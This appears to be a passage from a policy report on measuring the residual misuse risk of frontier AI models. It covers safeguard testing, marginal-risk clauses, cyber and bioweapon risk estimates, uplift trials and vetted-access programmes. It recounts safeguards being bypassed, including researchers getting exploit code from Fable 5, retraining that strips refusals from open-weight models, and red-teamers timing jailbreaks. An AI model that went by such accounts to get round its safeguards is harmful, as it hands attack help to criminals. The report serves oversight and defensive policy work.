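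The rate also doesn't measure how useful the refused help would have been. In the same week that it published the 91.5% figure, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score came from the version for approved security users, who have more access than the public. Astra's answers to the few requests that get through may now be far more useful to an attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the many that got through.

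### Testing before and after safeguards

To estimate residual risk, then, a company needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue for publishing both. By their definition, a pre-mitigation test uses a version of the model that refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation test uses the version customers get.

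They argue that the right decision depends on both how much dangerous knowledge a model has and how reliably it refuses. If a model has little dangerous knowledge and refuses reliably, it is probably safe even as a download. If it has little dangerous knowledge but complies readily, the developer may still be able to release it, but has learned that its safeguards will not be good enough for a stronger model. If it has a lot of dangerous knowledge but refuses reliably, it may be suitable for a monitored service but not for release as weights, and the developer should focus on preventing theft and harmful retraining. If it has a lot of dangerous knowledge and complies readily, it needs better safeguards before any release. Neither test alone can distinguish all four cases.

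FAR.AI's researchers illustrated this with four models from 2024, all long superseded. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. A separate filter classified 39 of these as unsafe, and an automated grader judged whether each model had complied with them.

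| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge, so they would have ranked as equally dangerous on a capability score. But GPT-4o complied at least three times as often as o1. If both models had faced the same attackers and each success had caused the same harm, GPT-4o's residual risk would have been higher by about that factor. Compliance rates alone would also have been misleading, because o1 complied as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew far less.

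The conclusion about each model depends on the limits chosen. With limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, o1 might be acceptable as a protected service, and the other two might be safe even as open weights. If the knowledge limit were 80%, all four might be fit for release. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the study, calls the limits "arbitrary benchmarks" and says that the exercise was not a formal safety evaluation.

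The small sample is a further reason for caution. A compliance rate of 10–15% on 39 requests means that a model answered four to six of them. Five out of 39 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 27%, so the results do not firmly establish that o1, Claude or Gemini is below the 20% line. The gap between GPT-4o and the rest is still large enough to take seriously.

Bowen and colleagues also answer the objection that one good test is enough because a developer only has to show either that a model lacks the dangerous ability or that it reliably refuses to use it. They reply that companies also need the results to plan for the next model and for when the safeguards fail. This is persuasive for a model close to a threshold. For a small model that plainly lacks the ability, a second test would add little information about present risk, though it might still be useful practice.

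The other, practical objection is that a version of a model that refuses nothing is itself dangerous, and making one solely for testing gives thieves something better to steal. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can manage this risk. By the formula, the test is worth doing if what the company learns reduces risk by more than the extra copy adds, which is much easier to argue if the company's security is already good.

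Like capability tests, safeguard tests give only a lower bound, because new jailbreaks may get round safeguards that held when the company tested them. Multiplying the two lower bounds gives a figure that is probably too low, perhaps by a lot. Bowen and colleagues recommend separately testing how easily an attacker can get round the safeguards, which would at least narrow the gap.

### When the weights are open

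Users can remove most of an open-weight model's safeguards, so the share of attempts in which safeguards fail rises towards 100%. At 100%, the newer model in the example adds 200 × 7% = 14 successes a year, so its residual risk equals its risk before safeguards. The company's own service would have blocked 97% of those attempts.

Bowen and colleagues tested part of this on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. Retraining the models to be purely helpful made them refuse far less often, and their scores on the chemistry questions did not fall much. An attacker who removes the safeguards this way therefore loses little of the models' capability.

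For such a model, the capability score becomes informative again. When two open-weight models have the same kinds of user, the one that gives more help with attacks will usually carry the higher residual risk, because no safeguards remain that could reverse the order. The tests have to match what users can do. OpenAI's framework calls for retraining the model when testing its capabilities if the company plans to release the weights. It also treats releasing the weights as a change that may make the company's earlier safety reports inapplicable.

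Some factors can keep residual risk below the upper limit. Large models need expensive computers, which rules out some attackers. Filtering the training data can leave lasting gaps in what a model knows. Removing knowledge after training is a weaker measure because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, a little retraining on a small dataset may restore it. Defences outside the company, such as repaired software, work against both open and closed models. But attackers may try more often when nobody is watching, so it would be unwise to assume that these factors leave the total below the risk before safeguards.

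Some services fall between the two cases. When Bowen and colleagues wrote their paper, Google let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro through its cloud service without restricting the data they used, which in the researchers' view made the safeguards trivial to remove. Google still held the weights and could have closed the service. While it was open, customers could make a version that complied with harmful requests, so the standard version's refusal rate would have been a poor guide to the risk. Users' ability to change a model's behaviour matters more than whether the company keeps the weights secret.

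### The dispute over marginal risk

The calculations so far compare a model with a world in which attackers have no AI help. Suppose instead that a rival has released an open-weight model that already raises every attacker's chance of success to 4%. Attackers now succeed at least 8 times a year whatever other developers do. The older model in the example, which also gives 4%, has a marginal risk of zero, because anyone its safeguards turn away can use the rival's. The newer model still adds 0.24 successes a year, because the 3% of attackers who beat its safeguards go from a 4% chance of success to 8%.

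OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its required safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause, its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

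The case for such a clause is reasonable. Safeguards hinder some legitimate work, as when a filter blocks questions from a hospital's security staff. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, the filter stops almost no attacks but still hinders the hospital. Strict rules at one company may also drive ordinary customers towards a less careful competitor, which then has more money for its next model. A company that ignored what its rivals had released would also be assessing its safeguards against out-of-date conditions.

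When OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. The main objection is that if every company reasons this way, standards could weaken collectively over time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives this warning after finding that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

In the example, the rival's unprotected model gives 4%. Another developer releases an unprotected model that gives 4.5%, which adds one successful attack a year, and argues that one more is not a meaningful increase. The next developer takes 4.5% as its starting point and releases a model at 5%. After eight such steps, attackers have free access to a model that gives 8%. AI then adds 14 successful attacks a year instead of 6, although each developer can truthfully say that its own release added only one.

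OpenAI's conditions would slow this down. The company may not release an unprotected model merely because a rival did, and it must check the overall risk. But much depends on how it applies these conditions, and the clause gives no number for a "meaningful" increase. The High category is broad, so a rival's model that barely qualifies could prompt a company to loosen the safeguards on a much stronger model of its own. In the example, removing the newer model's safeguards because a 4% model is freely available would add 8 successes a year, not 0.24. The marginal argument justifies loosening safeguards only for help that the rival's model can also give. The clause also does not require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards again if the rival repairs or withdraws its model.

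A fixed baseline makes the drift visible. OpenAI's High threshold for biology already uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Each of the eight releases looks like a small increase over the one before it, but the total has risen from zero to 14 since before the first unprotected model. A company could report both the marginal risk, to explain its own decision, and the total increase from a fixed baseline, to show how far the industry has moved.

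Marginal reasoning is also a much weaker guide for governments than for companies. A single developer cannot make its rivals keep their safeguards, so it has some excuse for treating their releases as given. A government that can bind all the developers in its market partly decides whether those releases happen. It may still have to accept a model whose weights are released abroad, since nobody can recall them, and open-weight models tend to follow the most capable ones within months. For the models it can regulate, a rule that let each developer match the weakest safeguards on the market would give up the main advantage of a common rule.

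## How residual risk is estimated and what the figures show

Researchers have to estimate residual risk because much of it consists of attacks that have not happened. They estimate it, or parts of it, by modelling attacks, asking experts for forecasts, giving people tasks with and without AI, and timing testers who try to get past safeguards. Most published figures describe risk before safeguards. The few that account for safeguards depend on someone's judgement of how well they work.

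### A model of cyberattacks

For hacking, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from stealing passwords to disrupting critical infrastructure, and give each kind a yearly number of attempts, a success rate and an average loss. For password theft, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per successful attack, which comes to $80 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts, a 50% success rate and a loss of $4 million, which comes to $100 billion.

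They then add the attacks that AI would make possible. They assume that if the public could use a very capable model, criminals would make 10% more ransomware attacks on large companies. They base the success rate of these extra attacks on tests in which a model must attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs, so they assume that 60% of the extra attacks succeed. This gives 5,000 extra attacks × 60% × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, completed 2 of 10 runs, which would give $4 billion. With only ten runs, two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

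Across all ten kinds of attack, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. In the last step, Anterola and colleagues adjust for the release condition by multiplying the harm by an exposure figure, which they set at 1 for a service open to the public. For other release conditions, the figure combines how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it and how often they escape detection, with an allowance for leaks.

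| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

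To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015). Anterola and colleagues chose $1 billion because the American legal definition of a catastrophe uses that damage figure. By their estimates, vetting meets this target, but safety filters fall far short of it.

However, most of the inputs are the authors' own guesses, as they acknowledge. They chose the attack figures to make the total $500 billion, and no measurements support the multipliers. The table's figure of more than 99% for the harm removed by vetting users restates what the authors assumed about vetting. The $500 billion figure is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 1.5% target would be about 7.4% at the low end of that interval and 0.74% at the high end.

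The total also changes surprisingly little with capability. It would still be $49.9 billion with a model that never completed the simulated attack, because most of the harm comes from extra phishing, fraud and simple malware, which the authors did not tie to the simulation. A model that completed every run would raise the total to only about $80 billion. The authors decided in advance which inputs would respond to the test, so the calculation cannot show that release conditions matter far more than capability. Such a finding would have strengthened the case for judging rules by residual risk.

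Other choices raise or lower the total. Multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack gives a success rate against large companies of 8.4% instead of 60%, a gap the paper leaves unresolved. The total counts only additional attacks, although existing criminals would presumably use the model too. If it raised the success rate of today's password thieves from 10% to the 12% assumed for newcomers, that alone would add $16 billion. The total also excludes any help that AI gives defenders. If defensive AI cancelled all the extra low-skill crime, about $18 billion of added harm would remain.

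The $1 billion benchmark fits the calculation badly because in the law it refers to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for millions of separate crimes. Password theft, for example, contributes $19.2 billion through about 1.9 million extra thefts of $10,000 each. Nearly all the single incidents that could cost $1 billion come from the two most sophisticated groups of attacker, which add only about $0.25 billion a year. A regulator who applied the benchmark to those groups alone would conclude that Mythos Preview needed no restrictions. Anterola and colleagues describe the $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference, and the 1.5% target should be given no more weight.

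The calculation is more useful as a list of things to measure. An auditor could replace the guessed multipliers with measurements of how often false identities pass a company's checks, how often attackers evade its monitoring and how often thieves take over approved accounts.

### Models of biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but did not arrive at a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. The product cannot exceed the smallest of those chances. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through the laboratory work, even perfect advice on planning leaves the overall chance at 1% or less. The estimate therefore depends on how much AI helps with the hardest practical stages, but existing tests mostly measure help with knowledge and planning.

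Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that researchers have no success rates to compare with their estimates, whereas a wrong figure for cybercrime will sooner or later conflict with records of breaches and losses. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence needed to set a threshold but do not set one.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk only from individuals and very small groups who make a virus in order to start an epidemic. The estimate uses six inputs: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill. Without advanced AI, Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with about 2,000 expected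 deaths.

Righetti then supposes that AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. AI meets the laboratory condition if, in a randomised trial, it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.0% and expected deaths rise to 14,000. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower estimates, in which the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths reach 8,000.

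All these figures are for risk before safeguards. Righetti left out new mitigations so that decision-makers could see how much they might help. The 90% intervals for the yearly chance are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI coach and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Much of the uncertainty is over how many trained biologists would want to start an epidemic, which no test of an AI model can settle.

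### Expert forecasts

Researchers can ask people to estimate a risk as a whole instead of building it up from its parts. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind chatbots.) The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

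In another scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if the makers of the most advanced models had to keep the weights private and defend the models against jailbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order had to screen their customers and orders.

Together these measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the 0.4% figure assumes both are in place, and DNA screening is not an AI rule. It could stop an attacker who used a different model or no model at all. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% therefore cannot be credited to AI rules alone, and the combined figure does not show their share.

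The median expert also forecast a slightly lower risk if half of non-experts could make live influenza virus than if AI did well on a written test, even though the first seems far more dangerous. Perhaps the experts took the test result as a sign of much wider ability. Either way, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two such forecasts means little.

The experts' record on timing is another reason for caution. Most participants thought that AI would match the top virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, then worked with the test's makers and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This mistake doesn't necessarily make the 1.5% estimate wrong, but the experts gave it for an achievement they thought was years away. They might reasonably raise their estimate of the present risk after learning that it had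 already happened, or decide that the test meant less than they had supposed.

The 0.3% and 1.5% are fairly close to the 0.15% and 1.0% in Righetti's own calculation, but this is weak confirmation because Righetti helped write the forecasting study and used some of its data. Few people work on these estimates, and they often rely on each other's numbers.

### A trial in the laboratory

A trial in the summer of 2025 suggested that the virology test meant less than the experts had supposed. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet,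 and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured uplift before safeguards.

The main result was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

That result does not rule out a benefit from AI, because so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At growing cells, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it. The group with AI also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that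 AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is therefore much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. It also tested only novices using models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find, so even a high success rate would not have meant that participants could carry out an attack.

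Few people had expected the result. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 specialists and skilled forecasters to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

Later, 65 of the 77 learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although 30 did not change their estimates. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. For this fivefold uplift, the median risk was 0.7%, roughly double the first estimate. The forecasters seem to regard laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles, so a given uplift in a trial does not raise risk by the same factor.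 Their estimates also cover more than misuse, because "human-caused" included laboratory accidents.

### Novices at a computer

Studies of work done on a computer give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that serves both research and harm. Some participants had AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet.

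In the study, accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for those with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, although it is presented as a ratio of accuracy. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Both studies gave people models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, but the results are far apart:

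| Task | Success or score without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts averaged 22.2% on the virology questions, so a novice with AI typically did better than a virologist. But in the laboratory, similar models made no visible difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to notice when the models gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, as the models often did. They also suggest that people may learn hands-on techniques more easily by watching someone else. Even the participants with AI found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

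This gap matters because companies rely heavily on written tests, as OpenAI did when it decided to treat its GPT-6 Astra model as highly capable in biology. That may still be a sensible precaution, since laboratory results take months and newer models may help more, but the test scores don't measure how large the danger is.

Zhang and colleagues also come closest to testing the models as an ordinary user would encounter them. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This is the share for whom an automated analysis of what they wrote found no sign of difficulty. Some of them may never have triggered a safeguard, because the tasks included many ordinary science questions. The result suggests that the safeguards of the time rarely hindered this kind of work. It is much weaker evidence about whether they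 would hinder someone who needs help with every stage of making a weapon.

### From testers' effort to a risk estimate

A company can also estimate residual risk by starting from its safeguards and measuring how long an attacker would need to get past them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work for a hypothetical company whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. Even an imperfect safeguard reduces risk if getting past it takes longer than most attackers are willing to spend.

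Specialists write requests that represent the help an attacker would need. Testers, who are paid well for succeeding, then try to get useful answers from the protected model, and the company records how long they take. A separate team works out how much time an attacker would lose to account bans, and the company adds this to the testers' time. The resulting curve shows how many requests the model has answered after a given amount of time spent getting past the safeguards.

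To turn the curve into a risk estimate, the company needs specialists to estimate how many people make a serious attempt each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time. They make the last estimate twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with the unprotected model. Safeguards slow attackers down, so a stage they would have reached in a month with the unprotected model takes a month plus the time lost to the safeguards.

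Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and a month's work with the unprotected model gives each a 10% chance of success. If 40 of them persist for a month, four succeed on average. If safeguards add another month of work and only 15 people persist for both months, an average of 1.5 succeed. To estimate residual risk, the company subtracts the successes that would have happened without the model and multiplies the remainder by the damage per success.

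Testing continues after release because users may find weaknesses that the testers missed. The imaginary company promises to improve its safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is approaching its limit. In one simulation, all the safeguards suddenly stop working, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers need time to finish their projects. A month is soon enough there, but it would be far too slow for a cyberattack that takes an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem and do not cover open-weight models.

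They call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and list six assumptions behind it. They say some of these are false, but that a company can compensate by choosing cautious values. For example, they assume that the number of attempts each year is fixed, so good safeguards deter nobody and a well-known weakness attracts no new attackers. They also assume that AI affects the risk only by saving attackers time.

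The most doubtful step in the estimate is inferring what attackers can do from what testers can do. Professional testers are probably more skilled than novices, so the estimate should err toward overstating the risk. But a novice needs little skill to copy a published method, so testers need to keep looking for published methods, as real users would. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well they do this.

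### Whether anyone could detect the effect of a rule

If a government requires stronger safeguards and they fail half as often as a result, then by the simple formula, residual risk from the models covered by the requirement also halves. The methods differ a good deal in whether they could detect this reduction.

Anterola and colleagues calculate that adding safety filters to a public service prevents $28.6 billion of harm a year. Crime statistics would probably not show this reduction, because it is only about 5% of the harm from all cybercrime, and the uncertainty about the total is many times larger.

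Forecasts have a similar problem. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of estimates for the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that would hide a halving of the risk. Researchers could survey the same people before and after the rule, so that disagreement between them would not obscure a change. But this would show only whether the rule had changed their minds, and experts who wrongly believed that it worked would also lower their forecasts.

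A trial could detect the effect of safeguards by comparing people who use a model with safeguards to people who use the same model without them. Active Site and Zhang and colleagues instead each compared people using models with people using the internet alone. The models in Active Site's study had no safety classifiers, while those in Zhang and colleagues' study had safeguards. Neither study isolates the effect of safeguards, and the two are too different to combine.

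Such a trial would also have to be large. If 10% of novices completed the work with the unprotected model and 5% with the protected one, researchers would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than five times as many as Active Site had. They could use fewer people if they counted completed steps or used tasks on a computer, but the results would be weaker evidence about real attacks. The models would also be out of date by the time the results appeared. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the trial ended.

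The time testers need to get past safeguards is the most promising measure, because safeguards affect it directly and a company can measure it again every month. Comparing the risk with and without a rule also avoids some of the worst uncertainties. If the rule changes only how well safeguards hold, the number of attackers and the damage per attack stay the same, so they cancel out when one risk is divided by the other. A regulator could then learn that the risk had halved without knowing whether it had fallen from 1% to 0.5% or from 0.1% to 0.05%. The regulator would still need to know the size of the remaining risk to judge whether it was acceptable.

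In a fair comparison, equally skilled testers would try the same requests on the same model, once with the old safeguards and once with the new ones. As with the filtered Kimi model, comparing this year's product with last year's would mix in other changes, including better tools for the testers. If testers needed ten hours per answer in both years, the safeguards might have improved just enough to keep up with better methods of attack.

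Even a fair comparison measures the effect of the safeguards, which a company might have added without any rule. To estimate the effect of the rule itself, an evaluator would need a comparison group of similar companies that the rule does not cover, or does not cover yet. Suppose the time per answer rises from 10 hours to 30 at the companies under the rule, and from 10 to 20 at the others. The evaluator could then attribute about 10 of the 20 extra hours to the rule, provided that both groups would have improved at the same pace without it. A suitable comparison group may be hard to find, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and many are subject to the same laws.

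## Who can reach a dangerous capability

Residual risk depends partly on how many would-be attackers can get a model's help. Access is easier to observe than harm, because a company knows which accounts it has approved, and an auditor can try to get one under a false name. Rules could therefore aim to change access directly.

### Access as an outcome

Access describes which groups can use a capability and which safeguards still apply to each group. "Access to Claude" is too broad to test, so the capability has to be specific. For example, a tester can check whether a member of the public, a vetted security firm or a thief with a stolen password could get a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack.

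Capability scores do not measure who can reach a dangerous capability. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest model for cybersecurity and biology, as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic made the Fable versions for broad release, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and offers Mythos only to vetted organisations. Without the safeguards, the two would get the same score, so they differ only in access.

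OpenAI has come close to measuring access directly. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, and its Red level is for specialists who test systems by attacking them.

| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
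|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

By this measure, the important boundary is between Blue and Red. Blue turns off the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses. However, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test. Blue users can apparently get a good deal of help with attacks when the task doesn't look like one the model has learned to refuse. A low completion rate on one set of requests is therefore weak evidence that users can't reach a capability.

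A restriction's written terms can also differ greatly from its effect on access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would have to cut off every customer, including Americans, to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

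For more than two weeks, the order cut off nearly everyone's access to the two models, but it hardly changed who could reach the capability that had prompted it. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's line of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which lifted the order on 30 June.

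### What to measure

The most direct indicator is how often a company approves the wrong people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the checks the company has used since October. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. They need a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test security by attacking systems. They must provide evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports, and can have up to 75 users. The top tier covers attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

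Auditors could test how well this procedure works by applying with false identities and counting how many get in. They would need many applications, because even if all of 60 fake applicants failed, the true success rate could still be almost 5%. It would take about 300 straight failures to bring that upper limit down to 1%. The test would also miss a real employee of an approved firm who later turns to crime.

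An access check can also wrongly refuse defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. A check that stops 95% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 4% of the defenders would admit 5 attackers and turn away 396 defenders. A regulator who counted only the attackers admitted would reward a company for refusing nearly everyone.

An attacker who can't pass the check may buy or steal the account of someone who has passed it. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell access or share it with outsiders, and since September it has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys. Anthropic requires organisations to attest that they replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, even the lowest tier must stop using long-lived keys.

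Such limits help less than they seem to. A key stolen at a random point in a seven-day cycle works for another three and a half days on average. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, so a thief with a comparable model would have time for several attempts. Useful indicators would be the number of hijacked accounts a company finds, how long each stayed active, and whether investigators posing as criminals can buy access. The number of accounts needs careful interpretation, because a company that looks harder will find more.

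Anyone who stole the weights could bypass all the account checks. Theft is also the hardest leak to measure, since a company that has detected none may have missed one. Auditors can instead count how many people and machines can read the weights, and hire attackers to try to steal a harmless file stored under the same protections. Improving the security of its weights was one of Anthropic's main reasons for delaying its next training run in November.

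A company can do well on all of these measures and still fail to keep a capability from attackers if another developer offers it freely. Models have to be compared one capability at a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it as separate capabilities, and notes that an attacker needs both. It gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged that Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, was a major advance in exploit development. Other models may therefore match a restricted model at finding flaws well before they match it at exploiting them.

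### The restricted releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The company had found that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wanted defenders to use that ability first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partner organisations that received the model for defensive work, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

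On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also given access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, at the time, it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had strong but imprecise filters, which Anthropic deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

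The June order then interrupted access. Mythos 5 became available again first to a set of American organisations, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

In August Anthropic tried a different way of widening access. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when people receive only a specific product, such as a patch. That is plausible, since nobody can ask a patching tool to write an attack, but a description of a flaw is also useful to attackers. The scans are meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own files, so the protection depends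 on how well Anthropic checks what customers submit.

Anthropic's main published result from Glasswing's first two months was that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that defenders benefited, but it does not measure how well the programme kept attackers out.

OpenAI admitted many more people from early on. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to TestingCatalog. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that it began expanding the programme in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In June it added a partner scheme that let security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their own products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). It introduced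 the Blue and Red levels in August.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses change with the user's level of access. OpenAI asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The default model refused. The trusted-access version wrote the exploit but would not use it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, prepared the live attack and broke into a test service. Such a request does not prove that the user has permission to attack the site, so safety at the highest level depends largely on approving the right people, with monitoring as a backup.

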